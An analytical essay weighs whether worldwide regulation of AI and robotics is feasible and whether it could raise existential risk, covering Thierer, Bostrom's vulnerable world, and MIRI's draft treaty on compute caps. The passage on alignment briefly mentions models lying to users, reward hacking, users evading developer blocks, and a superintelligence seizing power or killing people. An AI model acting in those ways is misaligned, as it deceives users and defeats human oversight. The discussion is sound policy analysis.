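# Global Regulatory Control of AI and Robotics: Whether It Is Feasible and Whether It Could Create Larger Existential Risks

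## What worldwide control of AI and robotics would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, and a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, often directed by AI. Many governments regulate one or both within their own territory. Worldwide control would mean binding rules in all or nearly all states, and a way to check compliance and act against violators. Its supporters argue that a capable enough AI system, or a destructive enough autonomous weapon, could do irreversible harm to people everywhere, including those whose governments had regulated carefully.

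Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, doubts this idea. His paper *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) asks how practical global regulatory control is, and whether efforts to reduce AI risk could create different and even bigger existential risks. He thinks a global regulator is both unlikely to work and unwise. These are separate questions, though, because a regime could work well and still be dangerous. An unworkable regime could also do a good deal of damage while governments were finding out that it didn't work.

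### What counts as an existential risk

In the usual technical sense, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an existential risk is one that threatens to end humanity or to reduce its future prospects permanently and drastically. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted the possible outcomes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In later work he replaced these with four plainer, roughly matching names, the first of which is human extinction. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach the level of technology they could have reached. In flawed realisation, they reach it, but in a form that delivers only a small part of the good it might have. In subsequent ruination, a civilisation gets that far in good shape and then decays beyond repair.

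Bad world governments appear in two of these classes. Under stagnation, Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world, acquires surveillance or mind-control technology good enough to defeat any uprising, and permanently stops further development. Under flawed realisation, he imagined an intolerant world government that has advanced technology but chooses to realise very little of its potential. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a similar category, the "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation stays intact but is locked into a terrible form.

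An outcome can be existential without killing anyone, but it must be permanent. People can recover from a dictatorship that collapses after sixty years, or from a twenty-year ban on a useful technology. A ban becomes existential only if nobody can ever lift it and most of what humanity could have become depended on the banned technology. Bostrom left open whether the interests of people now alive matter most. If they do, a delay long enough to outlast nearly all of them might also count as existential.

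Bostrom also described how too little control could lead to tyranny. A small group in command of the first superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) could choose the AI's goals and use it to rule everyone else. A control regime might therefore cause permanent tyranny or prevent it. Bostrom thought stagnation much less probable than sudden extinction, and he gave the flawed-realisation scenarios "substantial probability". These were one philosopher's judgements from more than twenty years ago, and they were not based on data.

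Thierer wants a narrower usage that keeps "existential" for threats to humanity's continued existence. He thinks that critics who apply it to, for instance, the effects of social media trivialise the word and make people less alert to the dangers that deserve it. Applied strictly, his definition would exclude a bloodless tyranny from his own second question, leaving mainly war and the loss of technologies that might have saved humanity from something else. But he doesn't apply it strictly. In the same study he repeats Bostrom's remark that stopping invention everywhere would itself be an existential catastrophe, which only makes sense on the wider definition.

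### From pledges to surveillance

The meaning of "control" varies at least as much. Its weakest form is soft law, meaning norms, standards and pledges that no court can enforce. In September 2026 President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement on AI. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, it dealt mainly with self-regulation. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers.

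National law is the next level of control. China's Generative AI Measures, in force since August 2023, restrict what chatbots may produce, including content on the "subversion of state power". They bind only companies within China's reach, and the government can loosen them. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Chinese policymakers had already relaxed some of their AI rules for fear of stifling the industry.

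The next level up is an international agency with inspectors. The standard model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that, more recently, Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an agency to oversee frontier AI (the most capable current models), along with mandatory risk assessments before release. Inspectors from such an agency could find out what developers are doing and tell other governments, without forbidding anything.

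A treaty that caps or halts development would work by prohibition. In the best-known request for a halt, an open letter of March 2023, the signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A treaty would instead bind states to such a limit, for a fixed term or until some condition was met, and would need to specify what happens to a state that breaches it.

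The most extensive form of control would be surveillance of research everywhere. Bostrom has considered what the world would have to do if some future invention let a handful of people wreck civilisation with easily available materials. In one of his thought experiments, everyone on Earth wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can step in before anyone finishes building the invention. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, summarises his position as an argument for more state capacity, above all in global reach and surveillance. The disasters Bostrom had in mind include some well short of existential, such as a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

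The answers to both of Thierer's questions depend on how strict the measure is. Pledges require only a signature. Inspection requires foreign governments to allow access to their data centres, and a cap requires the leading states to give up some of their lead and to believe that their rivals are doing the same. Universal surveillance would require the cooperation of every police force in the world, or a new one with authority over the rest. Stricter measures also tend to add more danger, since an authority able to stop any laboratory on Earth could abuse that ability, and imposing a cap on an unwilling nuclear power could start a war. Unfortunately, the stricter measures also have the greater possible benefit, and pledges, which are easy and safe, may prevent very little.

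The order is only approximate. A cap that affected only the few companies able to train the largest models might intrude less on ordinary life than a national censorship law does. But the differences are large enough that a single verdict on "global control" is of little use. An argument against putting cameras on everyone is not an argument against inspecting data centres, and the success of a voluntary code isn't evidence that a halt would hold.

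### What a regulator could measure

Most proposals for a cap limit compute, the processing power used to build a model, because nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists.

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, thousands of chips adjust those numbers again and again against huge quantities of text, images or other data, until the model's output improves. The work is arithmetic, and the unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The size of a run is a simple product:

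total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

The Nvidia H100, an AI chip commonly used as a yardstick for computing hardware, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of that, it performs roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip almost 800 years, or 10,000 chips about 29 days. Training at this scale therefore happens in large buildings that use a lot of power, which is why regulators find compute an attractive target for regulation.

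A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must test it for dangers, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties on developers above the threshold but still allow the training. A treaty could instead ban training above a threshold.

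However, compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. If this algorithmic progress halves the requirement, a model that used to need 10²⁵ FLOP needs 5 × 10²⁴ and falls below a threshold that used to cover it. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of the same capability.

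A finished model is harder to control than a training run because it is a file. It is easy to copy, and after a theft or a public release no authority can be sure of recovering every copy. Thierer contrasts this with drones and other robotic weapons, which are tangible and which governments can track. Someone has to build each robot separately, from motors, batteries and sensors that a supplier has to ship. AI chips are also physical goods that have to be made and shipped. They are less similar to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because computing power has an "essentially limitless" list of permitted uses, according to a Brookings scholar whom Thierer quotes, so an inspector who finds a hall full of chips still has to learn what they are computing.

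Thierer also cites a 2016 claim that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. This is true of small experiments and of running or modifying models already in circulation, but the arithmetic above suggests it is not true of the largest training runs. Much of the disagreement over feasibility is about which of these activities a regime would have to stop.

The software problem also applies to robotics. Much of the field's progress comes from civilian products such as self-driving cars and household robots, so most of the technology is dual-use, meaning it can serve peaceful or harmful ends. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Turning a camera drone into one takes an explosive charge and a change of program, so officials who count the drones in a warehouse learn little about what those drones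 will do.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Many binding laws on AI exist, but all were made by particular states or groups of states. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the most capable models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can be used for a wide range of tasks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, but not to a laboratory that trains a model elsewhere and keeps it off the European market.

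Laws in other jurisdictions have different aims. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's rules serve mainly to keep control of information. The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, while some states have passed their own laws. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and a broadly similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention can bind the countries that ratify it, but it does not limit the training of AI models.

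The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, and neither can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, is meant to give governments a shared body of evidence, as Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel stressed that governments need evidence in order to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027.

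Guterres wants something firmer. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even this would be a fairly weak form of worldwide control. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the approach "is not uniform global regulation" and that countries would make different choices. The hosts issued a political appeal without firm funding. Berliner Zeitung's report on the summit, *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, though the two governments have set up their own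 AI hotline.

No body has worldwide binding authority over AI or robotics. The UN Security Council comes closest. Under the UN Charter, it can make decisions that bind every member state once it finds a threat to international peace, and in principle it could find that AI poses one. Any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision. Technology executives and the scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the Council when it discussed the existential risks of AI in September 2026. IPS Journal reports that many members worried that the Council would intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

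## The case for a binding worldwide regime

Supporters of a binding regime think the lack of any worldwide authority is itself a danger. The most general argument for this is about technology in general. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

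### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for roughly the way the world works now, and it has three features. First, states' capacity for preventive policing is too limited to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone condemns. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, and in particular states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary. Many people and governments care a good deal about money, power or status, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation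 even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or an economic collapse of comparable severity. Bostrom sets this threshold below existential catastrophe because he thinks lesser disasters could also justify drastic measures. He also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. Anyone who defends a worldwide regime because of existential risk needs evidence for the stricter version, since evidence for the weaker one doesn't establish it.

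Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes too easy, as in his example of "easy nukes". When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would only have delayed the discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. If one person in a million then wanted to destroy a city, civilisation would not last. The threshold for "too easy" depends on the damage from each use. Most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation probably wouldn't survive if the same team could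 spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions.

In Type-2a, which he illustrates with a "safe first strike", a few powerful actors gain strong incentives to do something devastating. During the Cold War, each superpower came to have weapons, many of them on submarines, that the other could not count on destroying in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have survived fairly intact, and each side's fear of being attacked first could have led to all-out war.

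Type-2b covers harm that builds up from the small contributions of a great many people. The example is a "worse global warming", in which the same emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. In Type-0, everyone acts responsibly but is unlucky. The example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Bostrom regards this particular accident as wildly improbable, but scientists sometimes make mistakes about new technology. The designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

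Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe:

- restrict technological development;
- change people's motives, so that there is no longer a large population with the usual human range of them;
- establish extremely effective preventive policing;
- establish effective global governance.

He rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and extremely costly, but favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. He expects little from changing motives. Halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a handful of remaining people could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The remaining options are policing and governance between states. The extreme form of policing is the universal-camera scheme.

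AI appears mainly in a footnote, where Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world case of Type-2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. If this classification is right, the remedy is an enforceable agreement among a few powerful actors. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance helps much with Type-2a and thinks it could make things worse, since governments with tight control over their populations have fought the bloodiest wars. His argument therefore gives little support to monitoring everyone to prevent a race between states or large companies. It would give more support if superintelligence became cheap enough for a small group to build.

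The paper's conclusion is conditional, though readers sometimes take it as a plea for world government. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, there is a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He says he leaves out almost all the arguments on the other side and offers "no judgment about the overall balance". The governance he has in mind is narrower than a world state. It would need to settle only the disputes in which failure means devastation, and could leave governments to disagree about everything else. He mentions, without recommending it, that one dominant superpower able to impose emergency measures on other states would in theory be enough.

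Waiting until a black ball is in sight could leave too little time to act. Negotiating a treaty and setting up institutions can take many years, while the warning before a Type-1 disaster might be days or hours. Even a recognized threat may not be enough to secure agreement. For decades both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom concludes that the capacity may have to exist before anybody knows for certain that the world needs it. This is probably the most important step in his argument, and the most uncomfortable, because people would accept the dangers of a powerful institution to insure against something that may never happen. He suggests starting with partial measures where black balls seem most likely, such as closer oversight of biotechnology.

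### The argument for a halt

A case for halting AI development needs something more definite than the possibility of a black ball. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to supply it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Their argument depends on several premises, so someone who rejects any one of them need not accept the conclusion.

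The case for a binding worldwide regime begins with the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Its proponents think humanity could probably survive most AI disasters, including AI-assisted wars and new biological weapons. They worry more about a superintelligence because it could take power permanently, leaving nobody able to correct the mistake. It might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that did not include human survival. They consider creating even one such system outside the regime about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

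Proponents rely on expert opinion to estimate the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans on all tasks. Most respondents put the chance lower, and all the estimates are informed guesses about an event without precedent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance is far too high, since the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

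The main objection to this premise is that societies usually cope with dangerous technologies by building defences and adapting, as when software companies patch vulnerabilities and health services prepare for outbreaks. Scher and colleagues think at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, will be too hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get the necessary AI tools before anyone had secured the power grid. I think this is a good reason to expect serious harm.

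It is a weaker reason to expect harm nobody could recover from, because that depends on how far and how quickly a system would surpass human ability. The draft agreement also defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This makes the premise nearly true by definition, so the disagreement is over whether the systems companies are trying to build would have this ability.

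Scher and colleagues' next premise is that developers are not on track to solve alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, before someone builds a superintelligence. Engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training produces the numbers that determine it, and nobody can inspect those numbers to learn why a model made a particular choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. Users can still word requests so that models produce answers their developers tried to block. Models also sometimes lie to users, and some find unintended ways of scoring well on a task, which researchers call reward hacking. On this argument, if developers can't prevent these fairly simple failures, they are unlikely to succeed with a system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it.

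The paper doesn't claim to defend this premise in full. The failures show that the training methods of 2025 were unreliable, but they are weaker evidence of how hard the final problem is or how fast methods will improve. Some researchers hope to hand much of the alignment work to AI itself, in which case a short pause might be enough. OpenAI had a team with this aim but disbanded it, and Anthropic, another leading AI company, has one now. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Researchers would also need good reasons to trust the systems' help, or a way to get useful work from systems they couldn't trust. Automated alignment research could therefore fail, but whether it is more likely to fail than a long treaty between rivals is a matter of judgement.

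Competition is another argument for a binding worldwide regime. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. They admit that nobody knows how far the best current models are from superintelligence, so these figures measure the lead a country would give up, not the time left before a catastrophe.

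The same facts can support the opposite policy. If somebody will build superintelligence anyway, perhaps the most careful country should stay ahead, slow its rivals and use its lead to work on safety. Scher and colleagues cite the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for versions of this strategy from 2024. They reply that a lead is of little use if nobody knows how to align the resulting system. The dispute over racing is therefore largely about whether a careful developer would succeed at alignment where a careless one would fail.

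They conclude from these premises that restraint must cover every country and that someone must enforce it. They also think it should start soon, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities, and once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors. Governments might refuse, but Scher and colleagues expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the risk. They think the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country through a mixture of benefits and pressure. The premises, if true, show that partial restraint would fail, but they don't show that an enforced worldwide halt would work, or that it would prevent more harm than it caused.

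### Public calls for a prohibition

Requests for restraint have become more demanding since 2023. In May 2023, two months after the open letter calling for a pause, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they didn't ask anyone to stop.

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. The same year, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published *Keep the Future Human*. Its subtitle includes "Close the Gates to AGI and Superintelligence". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at about the human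 level in all cognitive work.

In October 2025 the same institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The ban would have no fixed end date. The statement is only a sentence or two long, and does not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met or how anyone would enforce the ban. MIRI's *Summary* of its own proposal describes calls for an international prohibition as widespread. Governments have been more cautious, and even Guterres's appeal in Bridgetown stopped well short of a ban.

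### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty showing what a ban might look like. A conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The draft has fifteen articles, with notes on arms control precedents. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example and expect negotiators to revise the numbers.

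The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. They would be the first, and possibly the only, members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would track chips, inspect sites and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other states could recommend amendments, which the Council could adopt or ignore. The regime would be worldwide, but the United States and China would control it. Brazil or India, for example, would be accepting limits that those two countries could change without their consent. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies and that a small council can act quickly.

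No one in a member state could do a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began, so either country could block it. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, because many of these models are already in public circulation. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it judged safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

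These thresholds are low by the standards of 2025, as a comparison with some known models and existing laws shows.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft agreement: approval and monitoring above this level |
| 10²³ | Draft agreement: limit on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | Draft agreement: ban on new training above this level |
| About 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model |
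| About 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a later model from the same company |
| About 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk above this level |
| 10²⁶ | California: duties for frontier developers above this level |

By the middle of 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit in the proposed ban. MIRI puts about 30 of these above 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. Many companies don't publish their training compute, so such counts rely partly on estimates. But the ban would clearly have limited new models to well below the frontier of 2025, and nothing suggests that the largest training runs have shrunk since. People could keep using existing models. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the leading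 naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

The limit was set low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and to leave a margin for algorithmic progress.

Hardware limits would reinforce the limits on training. Nobody could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the limit to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Few private individuals own that much computing power. States would have 120 days to find and declare larger clusters. Private owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

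The number 16 is based on computing time. If the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and run at half their peak speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range, but reaching the forbidden range would take impractically long. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Occasional visits would not reliably catch a run that short, so the draft provides for continuous verification through inspectors, cameras or devices on the chips.

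Export controls would normally allow tracked sales of AI chips between members and block sales to countries outside the coalition. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter, even among members, because AI chips last only a few years, while a country that built its own factories and then left the coalition could keep producing chips for much longer. Scher and colleagues think these controls are practical because advanced chip production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. The researchers note, however, that China is developing its own supply chain.

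The draft would also restrict research, to slow algorithmic progress. By one estimate, this progress has cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut it sevenfold by itself. Member states would have to ban or supervise work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Drug discovery, medical diagnosis and robotics for specific tasks would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep these narrow. That may be difficult, because officials would have to judge whether a project was likely to make general-purpose models much more capable, and researchers themselves often don't know this until they have done the work.

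The members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, military force against violators. The halt would have no fixed end. Scher and colleagues say it could last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be enough. Their stated aim is to build superintelligence eventually, once people know how to do so safely.

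They don't expect governments to adopt all this at once, and they sketch a hypothetical path in six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips. In the second stage they would add secure communication channels, confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The hotline Washington and Beijing have already set up fits this stage. In the third they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, and the full agreement would take effect only in the fourth. The last two stages are solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, which makes them easier to defend than the treaty as a whole.

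### What its supporters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would have drawbacks. The world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI for as long as the halt lasted, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Companies and investors would lose money. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, some of which could leak. A system for tracking chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government, although Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism.

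They also qualify the claim that the agreement would work. It would leave existing chips in place, so a state that broke away might have a short breakout time and could build what the agreement forbids before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen that time to a decade or more, but everyone would lose the safe uses of the hardware. The design also assumes that progress will continue to require large amounts of compute, and that existing models can't do much to advance AI research themselves. The second assumption was a judgement about the models of August 2025, and newer models make it less safe to rely on. If it failed, inspectors would have to monitor what AI systems were doing as well as how developers trained them. Both versions of the paper claim that the proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today".

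Both versions also acknowledge that there is no political will to implement it. MIRI replies that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it, and suggests that an alarming near miss or a surge of public support could quickly create the political will. That could happen, but Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt must begin before anyone has trained a dangerous system, and the kind of crisis that would persuade both the US and Chinese governments might come only afterwards.

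## The case against a worldwide regulator

Thierer doubts there will ever be the political will for a binding regime, and he thinks such a regime would leave the world worse off. A treaty that held would refute his forecast that a worldwide regulator won't work, but it wouldn't settle whether having one is wise. That depends on whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

Both rest on a general view of how governments should treat new technology. Under the precautionary principle, a regulator holds a technology back until its developers have shown that it is safe. Thierer prefers permissionless innovation, under which people are generally free to develop and try new technologies without asking first.

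He makes exceptions, writing that precaution is easiest to justify when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life, and he accepts that "killer robots" may call for some of it. He doesn't say how many of these conditions a harm must meet, so it is unclear whether his test would justify precaution against a takeover by a superintelligence. Such a takeover would be irreversible and catastrophic, but nobody can show that it is probable or immediate. Much of his disagreement with MIRI is about what governments should do when a harm is irreversible and its probability is unknown.

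### Why Thierer expects it to fail

Regulators have to define a harm before they can forbid it. In 2022 the Biden administration created a Disinformation Governance Board and faced a heated dispute over what counted as disinformation. Thierer expects such disputes to be worse at the global level, where some people fear AI propaganda and others fear that rules against it might lead to censorship.

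This is a good argument against a regulator with authority over AI in general, but a weaker one against a treaty with one narrow purpose. MIRI's draft treaty limits FLOP, which inspectors can count without agreeing on a definition of disinformation. States would still have to agree that large training runs are dangerous enough to limit, and so far they have agreed most easily on vague texts. At a conference in The Hague in 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action on military AI. It stressed safeguards and human oversight but also warned that adopting AI too slowly could leave a country at a military disadvantage, so each government could interpret it as it liked.

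Thierer's main reason is that he expects no major power to give up AI capabilities while its adversaries develop theirs, openly or in secret. In the month of the 2023 open letter, the British government promised £900 million for AI computing, and the United States had recently passed a law to subsidise its chip industry. A state that froze its own military AI might also become unable to defend itself against rivals that had kept developing theirs. Thierer calls this exchange of one danger for another "risk substitution".

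The spending shows that governments are unlikely to stop alone, but it is weaker evidence that they would refuse a deal in which their rivals also stopped and each side could check the other. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who want the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". Companies would approach superintelligence slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Kokotajlo defends recommending the plan even to an audience that probably won't listen.

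James Pethokoukis, whose newsletter favours faster technological progress, is also sceptical. His *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026) gives five reasons for doubting that governments will do much to slow AI, let alone create a global regime. They are competition with China (which Thierer also cites), AI's enormous potential benefits, political polarisation, the record of social media regulation and the Trump administration's inability to carry out a major governance effort. Several of these are facts about American politics that could change in a few years. In the same week, Pethokoukis also wrote that fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown.

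Thierer also argues that code is harder to contain than uranium. The world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000. He gives international efforts some of the credit, but thinks nobody can separate their effect from that of the high cost of making a bomb. He says material costs would not stop anyone from developing software.

His view that consumer hardware is sufficient for AI research no longer holds for frontier development. At 2025 prices, the 10,000 H100s needed to finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month would cost around $300 million. Even running the strongest public models now takes more than consumer hardware. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that briefly led an independent ranking of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It has 744 billion parameters,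 the adjustable numbers in a model. At one byte each, they fill 744 gigabytes, about the memory of ten H100s. Compression might halve that, but an ordinary home computer still couldn't hold the model in memory.

He was right about finished models, though. Low prices led businesses to adopt GLM 5.2, and in July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet. No government can recall those weights. A model that stays on its developer's servers is much easier to withdraw. On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

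Thierer also expects developers to move to whichever country has the most favorable rules, a practice he calls innovation arbitrage. This is at least as good an argument against strict national rules, since developers couldn't escape a rule that applied everywhere. He has to assume that some capable country will always stay outside a global regime to use the argument against one.

### Why he thinks it would be unwise

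Thierer would object even if every country joined, because he thinks people learn to make a technology safe by using it. Engineers learn what to fix from small failures, and banning a technology until its developers prove it safe deprives them of much of the experience they need to prove it. He cites historical work as evidence that American regulation cut this learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

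Bostrom answers that trial and error doesn't work for existential risks, since nobody would be left to learn from the error. Even when people could survive an error, the warning may come too late. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that experts often miss exponential growth. In early 2020 some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 because it was less common than flu. For over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. Something growing at that rate doubles about every three years, so a regulator who reacts three years late faces a problem twice the size.

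Still, safety researchers need systems to study. A cap at the level MIRI proposes would leave them with existing models and weaker new ones, and some dangerous failures may appear only in stronger systems. A halt would give researchers more time, but the value of that time depends on whether weaker systems show most of the important failures, and nobody knows whether they do.

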